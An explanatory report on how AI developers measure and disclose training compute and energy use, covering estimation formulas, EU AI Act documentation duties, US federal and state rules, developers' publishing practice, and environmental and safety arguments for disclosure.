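# Disclosure of Training Compute and Energy Use by AI Developers: What It Reveals, the Security Risks and the Policy Purpose

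## What the figures measure and who would receive them

AI developers train their models on large clusters of specialised chips, which do an enormous amount of arithmetic and use a lot of electricity. Governments, researchers and environmental campaigners ask developers to disclose how much computation, hardware and energy training takes. Some developers publish detailed figures and others keep them secret. People disagree about who should see the figures and about what they mean, because "compute" and "energy use" can each refer to several different quantities.

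### Training on thousands of chips

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token (the forward pass). The training software then measures the error, works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to it (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. Later stages adjust the parameters further by training on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning).

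Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, and the model would not fit on it. Engineers split both the model and the text across many servers, and the chips exchange partial results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example in detail. The company pretrained Beam, whose parameters anyone may download, on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) for 21.9 days. The run failed and recovered 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour because the system had to reload its last saved state and return to full speed. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks.

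Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, is a measure of speed. A chip-hour, often called a GPU-hour, is one AI chip running for one hour. Chip-hours alone don't measure how much arithmetic the hardware did, because a new chip performs far more FLOP in an hour than an old one.

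### Three relations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and that the backward pass takes about twice as many.

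The formula holds for a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of itself for each token, so $P$ must be the number of active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its compute roughly twentyfold. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Reflection AI put this at about 2% of the total compute for Beam's pretraining.

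The other route to the same quantity starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, writes it as

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ the utilisation, the share of that peak speed which the run achieves. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. Beam's pretraining reached 21% at a steady pace and 18% on average, counting the slow minutes after restarts.

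*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines utilisation as the tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by peak speed. A chip that mostly moves data may therefore look busy while its utilisation drops. Peak speed depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster at lower precision, so $H$ and $U$ must refer to the same format. $U$ must also be averaged over the same period as $L$. Beam's 18% covers only the steps the cluster executed, but only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the final model retained.

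The two routes differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that compared them on 23 estimates. That difference is tolerable for most purposes, because laws set compute thresholds (amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply) in powers of ten. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because outsiders using the hardware route usually have to guess the utilisation.

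Energy follows from chip-hours:

$$E = T \times W \times S \times \mathrm{PUE}$$

$T$ is the number of chip-hours and $W$ is the power each chip draws. $S$ is the server overhead, the power a whole server draws divided by the power its AI chips draw. It accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. Epoch AI uses 1.82, which it derived from a common Nvidia server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to the computing equipment. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) gives a global average of 1.58 for 2023, while Epoch AI assumes 1.08 for AI data centres in 2025.

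*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) leaves server overhead out of the four-term energy relation, because its measured power per chip already includes the chip's share of memory, fans and host processor. Applying the overhead to the paper's figures would count those parts twice. Converting energy to greenhouse gas emissions requires multiplying it by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the electricity supply.

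The hardware formula for compute and the formula for energy both include chip-hours. Someone who knows the chip and has either the compute or the energy figure for a training run can therefore infer something about the other.

### Which computation counts

All of these formulas require a decision about which compute to count, and developers can choose very differently. They can count only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model. They can also count all development compute, which is everything used to create the model, including experiments, failed runs and data generation.

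Developing a model can take far more compute than its final training run. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of one of their own projects, a language-analysis model. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, but the whole project ran 4,789 jobs over about six months and used 239,942 GPU-hours, some 2,000 times as much. That ratio probably does not apply to large models. Patterson and colleagues point out that repeating a month-long run many times is impractical, so developers explore on smaller tasks instead; in the one case they cite, exploration used about as much compute as the final run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, reports 1,472 failed runs that made up only about a tenth of development compute. Ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change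 one component to see its effect, made up another tenth. These ratios vary too much for a standard multiplier to convert a final-run figure into a development figure.

The European Commission's legal definition falls in between. It covers the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. The developer need not count evaluations, or failed experiments whose only benefit is "lessons learnt by humans".

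Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, is not part of training. It may well account for most of a model's lifetime energy use. Patterson and colleagues quote estimates from 2019 that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work (Nvidia) and 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud (Amazon). The line between training and inference has since become harder to draw, because reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference. For every GPU that adjusted Beam's parameters in that stage, roughly four to five others ran the model to produce attempts at tasks. Erben and colleagues would count this work as training compute, because the attempts depend on the current state of the model and cannot simply be reused to train another. A developer that reported only pretraining would leave this work out.

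### Level and recipient

Disclosure involves two separate choices, the level at which a figure is reported and who receives it. People who argue about disclosure often treat them as one.

A model-level figure gives the compute or energy used for one named model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, applies a strict standard, giving credit for hardware only if the developer states both the type and number of chips used for that model. A description of the hardware the developer generally uses earns no credit. A facility-level figure gives the energy use of one data centre, which may serve many customers or run both training and inference, so the figure seldom isolates a model. Company-level figures reveal even less about a single model. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019, and training its language model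 T5 took 0.0007% of that. Training runs have grown a great deal since, but a company total still combines them with everything else the company does.

Public disclosure means publishing the figure for anyone to read, while regulatory reporting means giving it to an authority that must keep it confidential. A developer can also share the figure with business customers that build products on its model.

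The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice for developers, calls for compute and energy figures for each model and sets how precisely each recipient may see them. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, may request training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities may request only its order of magnitude. Both may request energy use in megawatt-hours to two significant figures. Business customers receive neither figure, and the form does not provide for publication.

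Under a separate regime, data centre operators report each facility's energy and water use to a European database, and the Commission publishes aggregate indicators from it, as Ebert and colleagues describe. German law also requires operators to tell their customers once a year how much energy is attributable to them. An AI developer that rents its chips could learn its own consumption this way.

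A good reason not to publish a model's compute may not justify withholding it from a regulator. Even if data centres should publish their electricity use, it does not follow that anyone needs the figure for a particular model.

### From estimates to secrecy, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues published one of the first estimates of the energy used and carbon emitted in training language models. They ran several models for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and scaled the result up to the training times that the models' developers had reported. Their largest estimate, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, was for a neural architecture search, which automatically looks for a better model design.

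Two years later Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, reported that this estimate was 88 times too high. The search had used small trial tasks, which an outsider could not easily tell from the published paper, and Google's data centres were more efficient than average. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish their own figures, and did so for four large Google models. They also reported measurements for GPT-3 that OpenAI supplied: 10,000 chips, 14.8 days, $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and 1,287 megawatt-hours.

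This openness did not last. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. For OpenAI's later models, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds only scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents mainly about a model's capabilities and risks). Some developers, including Reflection AI, still publish.

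Those who want disclosure for environmental reasons argue that users and policymakers cannot take a model's energy use and emissions into account unless developers disclose them. Those who want it for safety reasons argue that training compute roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an authority can check it. Developers and some security specialists object that the same figures reveal how much computing capacity a developer has and how it builds its models.

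## What the law requires and what developers publish

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the US government requires AI developers to publish the compute or energy used to train a particular model. The EU requires developers to record the figures and give them to regulators on request. The US government briefly required confidential reports from the largest developers but dropped the requirement in January 2025. California now requires large companies to publish their emissions, but only as company-wide totals. So public figures for individual models are either voluntary disclosures by developers or estimates by outsiders.

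### The EU's duty to document

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. These models can do many kinds of task, and include the language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires a model's provider, the company that places it on the EU market, to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used.

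The provider keeps this documentation and need not send it to anyone until the AI Office asks. The Act exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence from writing it, unless the models carry "systemic risk". A company that fine-tunes someone else's model need only document its own modification.

Training compute also determines which models count as carrying systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, about thirty times as much as GPT-3. Critics dispute whether compute is a good sign of danger, and a provider may argue that its model is an exception. But the provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This is the only time the Act requires a developer to disclose something about its compute without being asked. The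 Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. Inclusion suggests that a model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, though the Commission can also add models below the threshold. The public would therefore learn only a probable minimum for each listed model.

Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in the figures they receive, to request only the data they strictly need, and to keep that data secure.

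For the first year, the Commission could not fine a provider that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left the duty to document compute and energy in place.

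The procedure for imposing fines has taken longer to settle. The Commission's consultation on a draft regulation for proceedings under the Act closed on 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a proposed five-year time limit for fines, which six kinds of investigative step would each restart, up to a cap of ten years. If these rules take effect, a developer that misstates a compute figure now could still be fined in the mid-2030s.

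### What the documentation form contains

The Act doesn't specify how precise the figures must be. That detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Oliver and Bommasani chaired the work on its transparency chapter, which contains the Model Documentation Form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign the transparency chapter still have to meet Annex XI, but they can show compliance in another way.

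The form specifies a different level of detail for each recipient:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
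| Compute used for inference | FLOP for a stated task, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

The developer must also describe how it measured or estimated its compute and energy figures. The form recommends about 100 words for the description of the energy method.

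The AI Office could use the reported chip-days to check the reported training compute. The form's sample entry for training time is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips plus 200,000 days on the newer H100. At their peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic (roughly $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ and $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second), those chips could perform at most $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in that time. The sample entry for training compute is $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. These samples only illustrate the format and need not describe the same model, but a developer that reported both would be claiming a utilisation of about 86%, far above the typical 30–50%. Training partly at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the H100's peak speed, could explain some of the gap. Otherwise the AI Office would have good reason to question the compute figure.

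Checking compute against model size is harder for mixture-of-experts models, because the form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. The AI Office would have to rely on the developer having included the active count in its description of the design or measurement method.

Oddly, national authorities may see energy use as precisely as the AI Office does, but compute only to the nearest power of ten. An authority that knows the type of chip could probably use the energy figure to estimate compute more precisely than the form is meant to allow.

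The energy entry covers only training. For inference, the developer reports the compute needed for a benchmark task that it describes, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 A100 chips. Oliver and Bommasani explain that energy use during inference depends on more than the model, so they limited the item to what the model determines. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a regulator can't estimate how much electricity a model uses in service without knowing how many requests people send and what hardware processes them.

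Regulators receive a completed form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Such a request is expected to come from an authority checking a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, that one company has built on another company's model. Signatories must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market.

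The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but it requires them to publish only an address where the AI Office and business customers can send requests. The Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training, which does not cover compute or energy.

### The "N/A" option and the Ombudswoman's inquiry

A developer may omit the energy figure only if it cannot estimate the energy used for training because a "compute or hardware provider" has withheld critical information. It may then enter "N/A" and say what kind of information it lacks. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so this exception could apply widely.

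Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to the exemption within weeks of the Code's publication and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission answered that it could judge the Code only as a whole. In October 2025 Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption contradicts the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

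Lagodinsky seems to have the better case on the wording. Annex XI lets a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption estimate it from computational resources, but does not mention leaving the figure out.

The estimate is also usually feasible. A developer that rents chips knows which chips it rented and for how long, because it pays for them. The form's sample entry of 200,000 H100-days comes to 4.8 million chip-hours, and an H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Multiplying these figures by Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server (1.82) and its PUE for AI data centres (1.08) gives about 6,600 megawatt-hours. With the global average PUE of 1.58, the total is about 9,700. So a developer whose cloud company refused to reveal the PUE could still estimate its energy use to within a factor of about 1.5. A developer that trains on chips designed by the cloud company itself has a better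 excuse for not giving an estimate, because cloud companies don't always publish how much power those chips draw.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, listed as case 3162/2025/MIK in Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to clarify why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested such an act so that the Code would apply uniformly.

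The inquiry closed in October. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), Anjinho encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data. The Ombudsman has no power to order changes, so this did not remove the "N/A" option. The option may protect developers less than it appears to, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could in principle pursue a signatory that entered "N/A" when it could have made an estimate, but it seems unlikely to do so after accepting the Code.

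### Plans for a common measurement method and a label

Article 53 lets the Commission adopt a common method for calculating compute and energy, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Until it does, each developer chooses its own method and describes it. The Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator responsible for much of the Act's enforcement in Germany, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the technical standards the Commission requested on AI's use of energy and other resources are not yet available, which leaves the detailed documentation requirements undefined.

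The Commission has ordered a study of how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI, and it sought evidence from developers in spring 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives a closing date of 15 May. The consultation covered training and inference, and was also open to companies that deploy AI or supply components and services. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission wants data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware, and asked respondents how easily they could obtain it. The answers are relevant to the "N/A" dispute because they should show whether cloud companies withhold data that developers need. The public will see only a summary of aggregated results that does not quote individual respondents.

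The study may lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, but it isn't clear how soon. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. The note listed energy reporting among the year's "de-prioritised" measures and a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. LexisNexis cautioned that de-prioritised measures might still go ahead in 2026, but the ordering suggests that the Commission cares more about compute as a trigger for safety duties than about energy figures.

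Work on data centres has moved faster. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the European Commission had proposed a common rating scheme and was consulting on minimum performance standards. Like the EU's existing data-centre database and the US Energy Information Administration's survey, the scheme covers facilities rather than models.

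### The rescinded US reporting duty

For about fifteen months, the United States had a stronger reporting duty than the EU has now, at least for the very largest developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected this work from intrusion, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order did not list the training compute total as a required item, so for models the total mainly determined who had to report.

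Companies had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. The government would have learned how much capacity a developer had before the developer trained anything. EU law has no direct equivalent for AI developers, since the form covers only models that have reached the market.

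The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel these reports under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule.

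### State laws in the United States

California and New York have since passed safety laws that use the same threshold, but neither requires developers to report how much compute they used. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes safety duties based on the same threshold.

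A developer that publishes documents under SB 53 reveals that it has trained, or has begun to train, a model above the threshold. The EU's list of systemic-risk models reveals similar information, but SB 53's threshold is ten times as high. As first introduced, a separate California bill, AB 222, would have required developers to disclose the energy they used in training.

Of these US measures, only a climate law, California's SB 253, makes companies publish numbers. Passed in 2023, it covers public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) puts their number at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. The first reports were due in the second week of November 2026 and cover scope 1 and 2 emissions, which are a company's direct emissions and those from the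 energy it buys. Reports on scope 3 emissions, those of its suppliers and customers, were to follow in 2027.

Hours before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the requirement to file the first set of reports but ruled the scope 3 requirement illegal. California could still appeal to the Supreme Court. The split damages disclosure by AI developers because of how emissions from rented computing are counted. Under the usual accounting rules, a company that runs its own data centre counts the electricity in scope 2. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company generally counts the resulting emissions in scope 3, because the cloud company buys the electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied heavily on rented computing, so their first reports under SB 253 could be accurate and complete and still leave out most of the emissions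 from training their models. Those emissions would appear in the cloud companies' totals, combined with those of other customers.

Marketplace noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before the deadline. Its article appeared a few days after the deadline and did not establish whether either had filed. Google and Microsoft already publish company totals, but Eric Masanet, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports generally do not list AI separately.

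### What developers choose to publish

The law leaves publication to developers, so practice varies widely. Some of the most useful disclosures come from companies that release their models' parameters. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, in 2024, Meta published training compute ($3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP), chip-hours (30.8 million on H100s) and estimated emissions (8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the local electricity supply). DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but it gave no energy or emissions figure. In 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2 that put emissions at 20,400 tonnes for training and eighteen months of use combined, but it did not report chip-hours. As a result, no single measure of training is available for all three models.

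The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by researchers at Stanford, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect changes to the indicators and the set of companies rather than growing secrecy.

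Even so, training compute was among the subjects on which companies were least open. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Mistral was in this group too despite its life-cycle study, presumably because that study concerned an older model. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' parameters but were also among the ten, so releasing parameters does not guarantee openness about training. This is a problem for the EU's open-source exemption, which excuses some developers from documenting their figures even though they might not publish them either.

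Counting companies or models gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one, so Luccioni and colleagues also measured disclosure by usage. They sorted May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, by what each model's developer had disclosed. Models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of this traffic. Another 14% went to models whose developers had published information, such as chip-hours, that outsiders could use to estimate the impact, and 2% went to models with directly reported figures. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps. Including them would probably raise the undisclosed share, since neither OpenAI nor Google publishes training energy for its main models.

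Some organisations now try to estimate the figures that developers don't publish. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, an openly documented method for estimating a range for the energy use and emissions of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Companies that pay for AI can easily track their token use and spending, but they mostly have to rely on estimates like these to count the resulting emissions.

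## The case for disclosure: environmental accountability and safety oversight

The environmental and safety arguments for disclosure rest on different premises, and they call for different figures.

### The environmental argument

Models differ enormously in how much energy they use. Luccioni and colleagues collected published figures for pretraining, ranging from 0.8 megawatt-hours for a tiny research model to 3,500 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They also compared the chip energy needed to answer 1,000 queries. Among models that generate text, Google's Gemma 7B used about 19 watt-hours and Cohere's Command-R Plus used about 3,400, some 180 times as much. A company that can do its work with the smaller model needs these figures to see that it could save nearly all of that energy.

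Outsiders can run this kind of test only on models whose parameters are public. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models, so buyers of those services depend on what the developers tell them. A company that has promised to cut its emissions to net zero also can't measure the emissions its AI use adds.

Luccioni and colleagues argue that policymakers also need data on AI's energy use to write evidence-based rules and make good forecasts. A grid operator deciding where to build a power line mostly needs facility-level figures, because a model-level figure doesn't show where or when the electricity was used. Model-level figures are more useful for long-range forecasts, because planners who know how much energy the last few generations of models took to train can estimate how much the next one will need.

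The public can't check the industry's claims. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, and it repeated the figure in a later report that Google commissioned. Luccioni and colleagues found no detailed calculation to support it. Without reliable figures for AI's climate benefits or its harms, people can't judge which are greater.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for disclosure that covers energy, training data, labour and many other topics. They call transparency about AI companies "an essential public good" that helps outsiders hold the companies to account, reduce harm and promote competition. Developers often cite competition as a reason for secrecy, so the two sides disagree about whether disclosure would help or harm it.

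Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about subjects such as training compute. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute ($6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP), energy use (570–760 megawatt-hours) and emissions (2–300 tonnes) in 2024. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, although it was still one of the three highest scorers in the index.

The environmental argument holds only if AI uses enough energy to be worth managing and models differ enough for the choice between them to matter. Developers must also be able to measure their energy use in comparable ways, and buyers, governments or campaigners must act on the results. A rule is needed only if developers won't publish without pressure. The 180-fold range is evidence that models differ, and the fall in reporting since 2022 is evidence that developers are unwilling to publish. People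 disagree more about whether the figures can be made comparable and whether anyone would act on them.

### How an unsupported figure spread

When developers publish no figures, people use figures from other sources. The best-documented case is the claim that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced the origin of this claim.

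In 2009 Google said in a blog post that an average search used 0.3 watt-hours. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. That October the researcher Alex de Vries combined these figures in the journal *Joule* to estimate that each interaction used roughly 3 watt-hours.

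This is a very weak basis for a claim about ChatGPT. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or its computing supplier, Microsoft, so he was speaking second-hand. The Reuters article was about the expense of adding chatbots to search engines, and a tenfold cost need not mean tenfold electricity use, since chips and buildings cost money too. The search figure was already 14 years old and dated from when search engines used much simpler techniques.

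The 3 watt-hour figure spread anyway. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 articles that Google News listed in April 2025 for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave that figure or the tenfold comparison, and another 22 gave other precise figures, probably derived from the same one. None of these 75 mentioned any uncertainty. Only five of the 100 articles told readers to be cautious or called for more transparency. A 2024 white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation funded largely by US electricity companies, also repeated the figure, bringing it to people who plan the power supply.

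The 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes for a neural architecture search was also misused. One of its authors posted it on social media, news outlets reported that training an AI model emits as much as five cars in their lifetimes, and people took this to describe AI training in general. Nine of the 100 articles were still repeating it in 2025. The estimate was far too high for most models of its time, since the same 2019 paper put one training run at about 12 kilograms. Meta has since reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the 2019 estimate, which makes that estimate far too low for today's largest models. Emma Strubell, who led the 2019 study, was one of the four researchers who documented the estimate's misuse.

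The spread of the 3 watt-hour figure is good evidence that unsupported numbers circulate when developers don't publish their own. It is weaker evidence for disclosing training figures, because the number concerns inference. Even if OpenAI had published the energy used to train every one of its models, journalists would still have needed a published figure for energy per request to correct the number.

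### Proposals for environmental disclosure

Luccioni and colleagues want developers to report each model's energy use and emissions at every stage, along with the hardware, location, electricity source and margin of error. They also want business customers to require disclosure in their contracts and public bodies to demand it from suppliers. They want governments to make the companies that build and host AI break their reports down by model, type of use and physical infrastructure.

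They also want location-based accounting, which counts the emissions of the local electricity grid. Existing rules also allow market-based accounting, which lets a company buy renewable energy certificates and report lower emissions while its data centre draws the same electricity.

In *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (September 2026) propose that EU and US regulators require disclosure of pretraining energy for any model that took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. They argue that developers can calculate compute from their training logs without revealing how the model is designed. Under the proposal, services that handle more than 10 million queries a day would also report their electricity use, the resulting emissions and their power usage effectiveness (PUE) every quarter. They present both thresholds as their own suggestions.

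The training threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP is intended to catch the largest runs and spare smaller experiments, but a run of that size is no longer large. GPT-3 took three times as much compute in 2020. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a run at the threshold would need about 70,000 chip-hours. With Epoch AI's allowances for server overhead and PUE, that comes to about 100 megawatt-hours, or 3% of what Llama 4 Scout used. The rule would therefore cover many mid-sized developers as well as the largest ones. That may be acceptable for environmental purposes, since the energy use of mid-sized runs adds up, but regulators would have to keep the reporting simple.

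Bahi and colleagues also want cloud companies to automatically give every AI customer energy and emissions figures for each job. This is probably their most practical idea, because it would remove the main excuse for entering "N/A" on the EU's documentation form.

The most prominent call for disclosure came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a speech at London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026 (United Nations, *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*, 2026). He proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which the big AI companies would measure their systems' environmental impact and publish the results in full. He said they should also commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. By then, he said, the data centres behind AI could use more power than all but five countries.

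The proposal drew on a report from a UN University institute. The institute's director, Kaveh Madani, gave the reasoning in United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026): "We cannot properly manage what we do not measure." Madani also described the initiative as a chance for the industry to correct false impressions of AI. Luccioni and colleagues similarly argue that exaggerated estimates also hurt developers.

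PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026) notes that the initiative is voluntary and came with no new rules. It is also unclear whether the initiative asks developers for figures on individual models. Guterres listed carbon, water and land footprints, but neither electricity nor compute. The United Nations summary of the speech describes these footprints as the impacts of data centres, and United Nations University wants figures that are comparable across companies. A developer could apparently comply by publishing company-wide totals, which would not help a buyer choose between two models.

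Comparable figures also need a common method of measurement. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) describes an effort, led by the French environment ministry, to coordinate the work of three international standards bodies on measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact.

### The safety argument

A government that wants to check whether a new model could help someone design a pathogen or break into computer networks must first know that a company is building it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the best input to monitor. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, and researchers' talent is hard to measure. Compute comes from physical machines that are expensive, countable and difficult to conceal. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, for example,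 draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and three American cloud companies own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

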